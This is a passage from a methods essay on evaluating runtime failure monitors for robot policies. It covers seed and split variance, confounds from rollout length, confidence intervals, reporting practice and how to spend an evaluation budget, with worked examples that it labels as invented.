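One standard deviation will therefore be at least twice the other 40% of the time, and at least three times the other 20% of the time. The ratio has to reach $\sqrt{39}$, or about 6.2, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold falls to 3.1 with five runs each, 2.0 with ten, and about 1.45 with thirty.

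If each simulated standard deviation comes from three scores, only one of the 69 comparisons on unseen tasks is significant under this test. In that comparison, which uses π0, SAFE-MLP's standard deviation is 11.85, 11 times the 1.04 of the cluster entropy baseline. No baseline varies significantly more than SAFE-MLP. The test treats the two monitors' runs as independent. If those runs shared splits, a paired test might detect smaller differences, but it would require the score from every run.

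Even cluster entropy's standard deviation of 1.04 on π0 is probably luck. The noise from π0's small number of failures alone should move the score by about 6 points from run to run. Three runs would produce a standard deviation that low only about 3% of the time, but one such entry is not surprising in a table this size.

Park and colleagues later tested many of the same methods with π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, again with three runs. One method, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. A large copying error suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

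| Method | ROC-AUC in *SAFE* | Balanced accuracy in Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster entropy | 72.1 ± 1.0 | 73.2 ± 15.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 71.1 ± 6.9 | 60.9 ± 5.7 |
| SAFE-MLP | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 80.1 ± 8.3 |
| Cosine distance | 70.3 ± 16.8 | 62.3 ± 3.5 |
| RND | 69.4 ± 19.4 | 52.0 ± 3.1 |

Between the two teams' results, cluster entropy goes from the smallest standard deviation to the largest, and RND does the reverse. Across the nine methods that both teams tested with π0, the rank correlation between the two sets of standard deviations is −0.48. With nine methods, this could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that some methods are reliably steadier than others. The sizes of the standard deviations are not directly comparable because balanced accuracy also depends on the alarm threshold.

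### Errors that every run shares

Suppose something in the evaluation makes every run's score too high by the same amount $B$. The score of run $i$ is then

$$y_i = \mu + B + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the correct average and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that changes from run to run. The mean contains all of $B$. But a standard deviation depends only on differences from the mean, and

$$y_i - \bar{y} = \varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon},$$

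so $B$ cancels out. Additional runs would narrow the confidence interval around a mean that is still wrong by $B$.

The audit by Li and colleagues found two errors of this kind in the evaluation of FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). One comes from rollout length. The step counter uses no sensor data, yet on the PushT task its balanced accuracy is about 26 points higher than FIPER's (95% interval 21 to 31).

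The counter does well because all 198 failed test rollouts of PushT ran to the limit of 38 steps, and nearly all of the 102 successful ones ended earlier. It flagged every failure and only 5.9% of the successes. FIPER flagged 98.3% of the failures but also 55.9% of the successes, so it scored lower than the counter almost entirely because of false alarms. A high balanced accuracy in this test is therefore not evidence that a monitor can recognize a failure from what the robot sees or does, though this doesn't mean that FIPER itself was measuring time.

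The counter has no weights to train, so it gets the same score with every seed as long as the calibration and test rollouts stay the same. It would be the most stable monitor in the comparison if stability were measured by the standard deviation across seeds.

Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on what rollout length alone can achieve. Let $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ be the shares of successful and failed rollouts that have ended by step $\tau$. A monitor that uses only the step number has a balanced accuracy of at most

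$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_{\tau}\left[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]\right).$$

On PushT, 99% of successes and no failures ended before the final step, so the limit is 99.5%. Anyone can calculate this limit from the rollouts' lengths and outcomes, without running a monitor. It was at least 76% in 21 of the 25 sets of rollouts that Li and colleagues collected from three earlier projects.

The effect varies by task. The counter matched or beat FIPER on four of the five FIPER tasks, but on a stacking task it never raised an alarm and scored 50.0%, compared with 73.2% for FIPER. Its threshold came from successful calibration rollouts, and no test rollout lasted long enough to exceed it.

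Time-weighted accuracy can reveal the problem, while running more seeds would not. This measure gives less credit for a caught failure the later the alarm comes. On PushT, the counter's score falls to 52.5% and FIPER's to 55.4% under this measure, and the counter is not significantly ahead of FIPER on any of the five tasks.

The other shared error came from the choice of settings. FIPER's procedure selects the length of its averaging window and the type of threshold by their time-weighted accuracy on the test rollouts. Li and colleagues split the test rollouts into two halves, chose the settings on one half, scored them on the other, and then swapped the halves. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 4.0 points on average, and by 15.3 points on a task with only 20 test rollouts. All five seeds used the same settings, so the spread across seeds does not reflect this inflation.

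Wrong labels are also the same in every run, but they are probably too rare to matter much in the Franka rollouts that Gu and colleagues released. Li and colleagues found that the recorded outcome disagrees with the file name in 12 of the 1,464 rollouts.

### How much of the length effect remains in SAFE

Gu and colleagues guarded against the length effect by cutting each task's LIBERO rollouts to equal length. On SimplerEnv and the Franka arm, they ran every rollout of a task for the same time, whether or not it succeeded. Shortening rollouts makes a large difference to ROC-AUC on LIBERO. When Li and colleagues scored each of π0-FAST's LIBERO rollouts by its least likely token, the ROC-AUC fell from 88% on full rollouts to 63% on shortened ones. A similar score based on entropy fell from 81% to 54%.

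After the cut, the step counter's pooled AUC is still 58.7%, mostly because of the one task that π0-FAST never completes. The cut doesn't shorten that task because it has no successful rollouts, so it keeps its full 104 steps and the counter gives all of the task's 50 failures the highest score. Without this task, the AUC is 45%.

Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained monitors, so it is unclear whether this effect contributes to SAFE-MLP's 80.4%. Unlike the errors in the FIPER evaluation, the effect would vary between runs, because it depends on whether the impossible task is among the three unseen ones. It would therefore tend to change the spread as well as the mean.

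### Stable across what?

Researchers use "stable" for several properties. Park and colleagues, for instance, call their monitor stable because its balanced accuracy stays between 91% and 97% on seen and unseen tasks in two real-robot sets. Elsewhere they use the word for results that change little when they adjust two settings of the training loss. Gu and colleagues describe a third property. The table lists five kinds of stability that matter to someone choosing a monitor, and the experiment that would test each one.

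| Stable across | What the experiment changes | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The random choices in training | The policy, the unseen tasks and their rollouts |
| Splits | Which tasks are unseen | The policy, the benchmark and the set of seeds |
| Kinds of task | The skill or category that is unseen | The policy and the robot |
| Policy versions | The policy, with new rollouts | The trained monitor, the tasks and the robot |
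| Robots | The robot, with new rollouts | The trained monitor and, where possible, the tasks |

SAFE's standard deviations include variation from both random seeds and task splits, so a low value would be evidence that a monitor is stable across both. When the split is fixed, a low standard deviation is evidence of stability across seeds only.

To show that a monitor is stable across kinds of task, researchers need to report each kind separately. The average over randomly chosen tasks can be steady even when a monitor fails on an entire category, as long as each test set contains a similar mixture of categories. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that works from the policy's actions. Its tests include a grid in which each row is a category of household tasks used for training and each column is a category used for testing. A monitor that is stable across categories would have similar scores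 in all the cells.

A new version of the policy is a harder test for any monitor that reads the policy's internal features. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. They trained a monitor on ten runs of one task, set its threshold on five more, and later switched to another task with no signal to the monitor. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the policy, so the switch changed both the task and the policy's weights.

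On the original task, the monitor's per-task AUC averaged 62%. After the task and the policy changed, it averaged 53.6%, close to guessing. With π0, however, the AUC barely moved, from 58.2% to 58.1%. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show whether the task or the policy caused the drop for the other VLAs. Running the new version of the policy on the original task would separate the two effects. The monitors also had very little training data. With hundreds of rollouts, a monitor's AUC might fall less, or it might start higher and fall further.

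Jadhav and colleagues got better results by refitting only the monitor's last layer after every run, using the run's outcome. This method averaged 65.6% after the switch. On the original task, however, it averaged 56%, which was worse than the monitor without updates, so updating a monitor can make it less accurate when the task stays the same.

*ActProbe* tests a change in policy more cleanly, because the benchmark stays the same. A monitor trained only on rollouts of GR00T reached AUCs of 58.1 to 70.2% on rollouts of π0.5 in six task categories. This is better than chance and suggests that signs of failure in the actions carry over to some extent between policies. GR00T and π0.5 are different policies rather than versions of the same one, so the result doesn't show how much a routine update would matter.

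Tests across robots are rarer. *FPC-VLA* (2025) trained a supervisor, a vision-language model that predicts failures and suggests corrections, on data from the Google Robot and used it on the WidowX arm without retraining. The arm's success rates were competitive with those of other systems. But a success rate also depends on the policy and the corrections, so it doesn't measure how well the supervisor recognized failures on the new arm. A separate ROC-AUC or false-alarm rate for that arm would measure this more directly.

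This test is hard to apply to SAFE, because each SimplerEnv robot's policy needed its own monitor. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their monitors would transfer to a new robot, or from simulation to the real world.

### What the engineer can take from a small spread

If the mean is well above 50 and the runs use different splits, a small standard deviation is evidence that the average doesn't depend heavily on one lucky draw of tasks. With enough runs, the engineer could expect another team to get a similar average from the same rollouts. If only the seed changes, a small standard deviation means retraining the monitor should make little difference on those unseen tasks, so she would probably gain little by training several copies and choosing between them.

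SAFE-MLP's standard deviation of 5.9 on the Franka arm is for scores that each cover three tasks. If tasks vary independently, scores for single tasks, such as her fourteenth, would vary about $\sqrt{3}$ times as much, or roughly 10 points. If she later updates the policy, that estimate would not apply until she had tested the monitor on rollouts from the new version.

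## How to design and report the evaluation

To estimate how SAFE-MLP might do on a fourteenth Franka task, the engineer has to guess how much its score varies from task to task, because the published tables contain only averages. Gu and colleagues could have given her that information without recording another rollout, by testing each of the thirteen tasks as unseen and printing the thirteen scores. This procedure would produce them:

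1. Name the tasks that the claim is about, such as the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, or any new tabletop task for the same arm and policy.
2. Write down what counts as success, when a rollout ends and how to calculate the score.
3. Before training any monitor, divide the tasks into groups so that each task is unseen exactly once.
4. Run every monitor on every split with the same set of seeds.
5. Choose settings and alarm thresholds only on rollouts of seen tasks, separately for each split.
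6. For a claim about new tasks, calculate the uncertainty from the variation between splits, not between single runs.
7. Publish the score for each task, split and seed, with the numbers of failures and successes.

### Decisions to make before the first run

The claim in step 1 determines what counts as one independent observation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, the robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job depends on how the earlier ones left the workspace. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as the unit, or modelling the dependence between its jobs. When the claim is about how a monitor performs on new tasks, the unit is the task or the split. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that half of the 40 papers that report tests on unseen objects used ten objects or fewer.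 Repeated grasps of the same ten objects do not increase the number of independent observations for a claim about unseen objects.

Success needs a written definition because people disagree about it. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one a success. For a monitor, a disagreement like this decides whether an alarm was correct or false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behavior write the criteria and somebody else judge the rollouts, so that vague wording is easier to notice. The LBM team at Toyota Research Institute (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, had a second group of people re-check about 27% of nearly 2,700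 real rollouts, and their verdicts on success differed from the original ones in 2.3% of cases.

Teams should publish the starting position of every rollout. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five matched starting positions, both policies always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth. A monitor could get a good ROC-AUC on such rollouts just by recognizing the fourth position. After a reorganization of the laboratory, one of these policies went from 13 successes in 20 attempts to none in 8, from the same positions. A team that adds new rollouts to an old data set should therefore repeat a few of the old ones first.

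Li and colleagues fixed the analysis plans for their original audits before they read any results, recorded later changes as dated amendments and labelled later ideas as exploratory. They also decided beforehand how large a gain would matter, setting a target of 2 points of ROC-AUC for a test with 1,248 rollouts. In that test, adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised ROC-AUC by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.62). They report that the gain fell short of the target, although it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

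Teams should also fix the number of runs in advance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that a standard test becomes invalid if a team adds trials after an inconclusive result. The same mistake is easy to make with seeds because each one takes so little time to run. A team that keeps adding seeds until the interval for its monitor's lead excludes zero will often find a lead even when the two monitors are equally good.

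### Ten tasks in five splits

Suppose a team divides ten tasks into five pairs and holds out one pair at a time, using three seeds for each held-out pair. The scores in this example are invented.

| Split | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 1 |
| D | 61 | 65 | 63 | 63 | 2 |
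| E | 78 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 1 |

The overall mean is 77. The standard deviation across seeds is about 1.5, calculated by averaging the five variances in the last column and taking the square root. The standard deviation of the five split means is about 10. The right interval around 77 depends on the claim being made.

| Calculation | 95% interval | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds within the five fixed splits | 77 ± 0.9 | The average after retraining on the same splits and rollouts |
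| All 15 runs treated as independent | 77 ± 5.2 | None: the runs are not independent |
| The five splits as units | 77 ± 12.4 | The average on new tasks, if the splits are independent |

The 15 runs have a standard deviation of 9.4, so the usual formula gives a standard error of $9.4/\sqrt{15} = 2.4$ and a 95% interval of ±5.2. But the three runs on split D use the same two tasks and get almost the same score, so the second and third add little information about other tasks. If we use the five split means instead, the standard error is $10.0/\sqrt{5} = 4.5$ and the multiplier is 2.78, which gives an interval of about ±12.

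The error gets worse with more seeds. With 30 seeds per split and the same means and standard deviations, treating all 150 runs as independent would give an interval of ±1.5. Using the splits as units would still give ±12.4, because the team would still have tested only ten tasks.

A team that ran only split C would report 89 ± 1, where the 1 is a standard deviation across seeds. That result is accurate for the two tasks in split C, but it is 12 points above the average for all ten tasks, and readers would not know that the result on split D was 63.

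The ±12.4 interval is still too narrow, because any two of the five training sets share six of their eight tasks. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for this overlap widens it to ±18.7.

### A model results table

The next table adds a baseline monitor and the scores for single tasks, also invented. It assumes 50 rollouts per task.

| Unseen tasks | Failures per task | New monitor, each task | New monitor, split | Baseline, split | Difference |
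|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 and 2 | 18, 25 | 88, 78 | 83 (1) | 80 (2) | 3 |
| B: 3 and 4 | 22, 15 | 75, 69 | 72 (2) | 70 (1) | 2 |
| C: 5 and 6 | 27, 20 | 93, 85 | 89 (1) | 83 (2) | 6 |
| D: 7 and 8 | 24, 12 | 74, 52 | 63 (2) | 64 (3) | −1 |
| E: 9 and 10 | 19, 23 | 80, 76 | 78 (1) | 73 (1) | 5 |
| Mean | 20.5 | 77 | 77 ± 12.4 | 74 ± 9.5 | 3.0 ± 3.4 |

A caption for it could read:

> Values are ROC-AUC (%) on unseen tasks, computed within each task and averaged over the two unseen tasks in a split. Each of the ten tasks is unseen in one split, and both monitors use the same five splits and three seeds. The seed changes the monitor's initial weights and the shuffle of rollouts from seen tasks. The policy and the 500 recorded rollouts are the same in every run. Settings were chosen using validation rollouts from seen tasks. Parentheses show the standard deviation over the three seeds,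 calculated with n−1 in the denominator. The ± values are half the width of a 95% t-interval that treats the five splits as units and does not correct for the training tasks they share.

The per-task scores show that the new monitor is close to guessing on task 8, where it scores 52. For an engineer whose new task resembles task 8, that score is more useful than the mean of 77.

These scores also show why the team has to fix the pairs in advance. Suppose it saw the results and then re-paired strong tasks with weak ones: 5 with 8, 1 with 4, 6 with 7, 9 with 3, and 2 with 10. If each task kept its score, the mean would still be 77, but the split means would range only from 72.5 to 79.5 and the interval would shrink from ±12.4 to ±3.3.

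The last column follows Miller's recommendation to publish the paired difference between two models with its interval and the correlation between their scores. Here the correlation is 0.99, so the interval for the difference is narrow. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For a monitor, this means reporting the number of tasks and splits as well as the number of rollouts.

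Some recent robotics papers already explain what their error bars leave out. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) notes that its plots show the uncertainty due to the number of rollouts, "not variation across tasks". The Toyota team says its plots describe individual trained policies and exclude the randomness of training. It pools all the rollouts when averaging over several tasks, and considers the resulting error negligible in practice. Pooling is reasonable for an average over the same tasks, but the interval would be too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

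*ChunkTrust* (2026), which adapts how many planned actions a robot carries out before it plans again, reports two intervals for its gain in success rate. The gain across its 50 tasks is 6.8 points, and resampling the tasks gives an interval of 3.8 to 10.0. On an exactly matched subset, the gain is 7.6 points, and resampling individual rollouts gives a narrower interval of 5.1 to 10.1, although the subset contains fewer rollouts. The paper states which units it resampled for each interval, so readers can choose the one that fits their question. Under an author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should also state how they calculated their intervals and what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors.

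### Overstated and supported sentences

In each row, both sentences use the same numbers from the example.

| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
| The monitor reaches a ROC-AUC of 89 ± 1 on unseen tasks. | The monitor averages 77 on unseen tasks, with pairs of tasks ranging from 63 to 89. |
| A standard deviation of only 1.5 shows that the monitor is stable. | A new seed typically moves the score on a given pair of tasks by one or two points. Scores for different pairs have a standard deviation of about 10. |
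| The new monitor outperforms the baseline by 3 points on unseen tasks. | The new monitor scores higher on four of five splits. Its average lead is 3.0 points (95% interval −0.4 to 6.4), so the two may be equally good on new tasks. |

The supported versions are longer, but a team can still use them to say that its monitor did well. For example, the low variation across seeds in the second row is an advantage for anyone who has to retrain the monitor.

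### Where to spend a fixed budget

Fifteen training runs per monitor usually take little time, because most monitors are small. Using one graphics card, Podolinsky and colleagues measured training times on LIBERO-X of 6.8 seconds for VLA-TuG, 43.5 for SAFE-LSTM and 114.5 for SAFE-MLP. At those speeds, fifteen runs take under two minutes for VLA-TuG and about half an hour for SAFE-MLP. Trying 12 settings in every SAFE-MLP run would take just under six hours, unattended. On a real robot, a person usually has to reset the scene before each rollout. If a rollout and its reset take two minutes, the 780 Franka rollouts take 26 hours of somebody's time.

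The harder choice is therefore between more tasks and more rollouts per task. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of a monitor's true ROC-AUC across tasks, $w/m$ the variance that rollout noise adds to one task's score with $m$ rollouts, and $c$ the effort of setting up a new task, measured in rollouts. A total budget of $B$ rollouts pays for $B/(c+m)$ tasks, so the variance of the average as an estimate for new tasks is

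$$\frac{(S^2 + w/m)(c+m)}{B},$$

which is smallest when

$$m = \frac{\sqrt{wc}}{S}.$$

For a ROC-AUC of 64 and equal numbers of failures and successes, as on the Franka arm, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a $w$ of about 3,070. The best number of rollouts per task is then roughly:

| Effort of setting up a task | Tasks differ a lot ($S = 12$) | Tasks differ little ($S = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rollouts | 10 | 25 |
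| 20 rollouts | 21 | 50 |
| 60 rollouts | 36 | 86 |

Both values of $S$ are assumptions. If setting up a task takes as much effort as 20 rollouts, 26 tasks with 20 rollouts each take the same total effort as 13 tasks with 60 each. If $S$ is 12, using 26 tasks instead of 13 lowers the standard error for new tasks from 3.9 to 3.4 points. The gain is modest, but the monitor also trains on twice as many tasks, which may help it generalize.

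*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) shows that an average over many tasks loses little precision when each task has few rollouts. It drew smaller samples 10,000 times from a pool of 50 rollouts for each of 54 task variants. With six rollouts per variant, 88% fewer than in the full pool, 95% of the average scores fell between 30.7 and 38.5, within about 4 points of the mean of 34.6. This range reflects only random variation between rollouts, because every sample used the same 54 variants.

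Scores for single tasks are more uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten rollouts per task and warns that this makes a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 points in either direction. It recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. The same calculation applies to a false-alarm rate, which is also a proportion, but the sample size is the number of successful rollouts. The survey of robot hands found that 19 of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments do not report the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for their results.

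The engineer cares only about the fourteenth task, so she should use her own rollout budget on it. With sixty rollouts, half of them failures, she could estimate the monitor's ROC-AUC on that task with a standard error of about 7 points. If $S$ is 12, a prediction from the thirteen old tasks would have a standard error of about 12.6 points.

Comparing two monitors takes more tasks than most robot experiments have. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models:

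$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For monitors, $n$ is the number of tasks and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the measured paired differences across tasks. The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. SAFE-MLP leads the cosine method by about 4 points in simulation. Detecting a 4-point lead takes 71 tasks if $\omega$ is 12 points and 18 tasks if $\omega$ is 6. With thirteen tasks, the smallest lead a team could reliably detect is about 9 points if $\omega$ is 12 and 5 points if $\omega$ is 6. The formula is slightly optimistic for so few tasks, but a team can use it before recording anything to decide whether a comparison is worth attempting.

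A team can compare two monitors on stored rollouts, but it needs new trials to find out whether acting on their alarms helps the robot. Sequential tests can save many of these trials by letting the team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With a maximum number of trials fixed beforehand, the test by Snyder and colleagues distinguished two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92% after about 20 of the 50 trials recorded for each. It couldn't distinguish rates of 68% and 76% even after 100 trials each. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also gives credit for partial progress on a task, and its sequential test needs up to 70% fewer rollouts than a test with a fixed number of trials.

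Extra seeds are the lowest priority, unless a pilot with two or three seeds on a few splits shows that they matter. In the five-split example, suppose the team can do only three runs. Three seeds on one split would estimate the average on new tasks with a standard error of 10.0 points. One seed on each of three splits would reduce that to 5.8. The first design would look more precise despite being less informative, because its reported standard deviation would be about 1.5 instead of about 10.

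### When only one split is affordable

Sometimes each split requires a lot of training, either because the monitor is a large vision-language model that takes days to fine-tune or because the team wants tasks that are new to the policy too and must retrain it for every split. In that case, the team should choose the unseen tasks before training and include as many as it can. If it has only two, it can do little more than report both scores. With 43, as in the new-task split of Podolinsky and colleagues, it can resample the tasks to estimate how much the score depends on them, although every score still comes from one set of training tasks.

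Bouthillier and colleagues recommend repeated resampling rather than a single fixed test set because it makes small improvements easier to detect. If a fixed set is the only option, the claim can cover only those tasks. For split C, a supported claim would be: "On tasks 5 and 6, the monitor averages 89 over three seeds (SD 1). We did not measure how the score would change with other unseen tasks."
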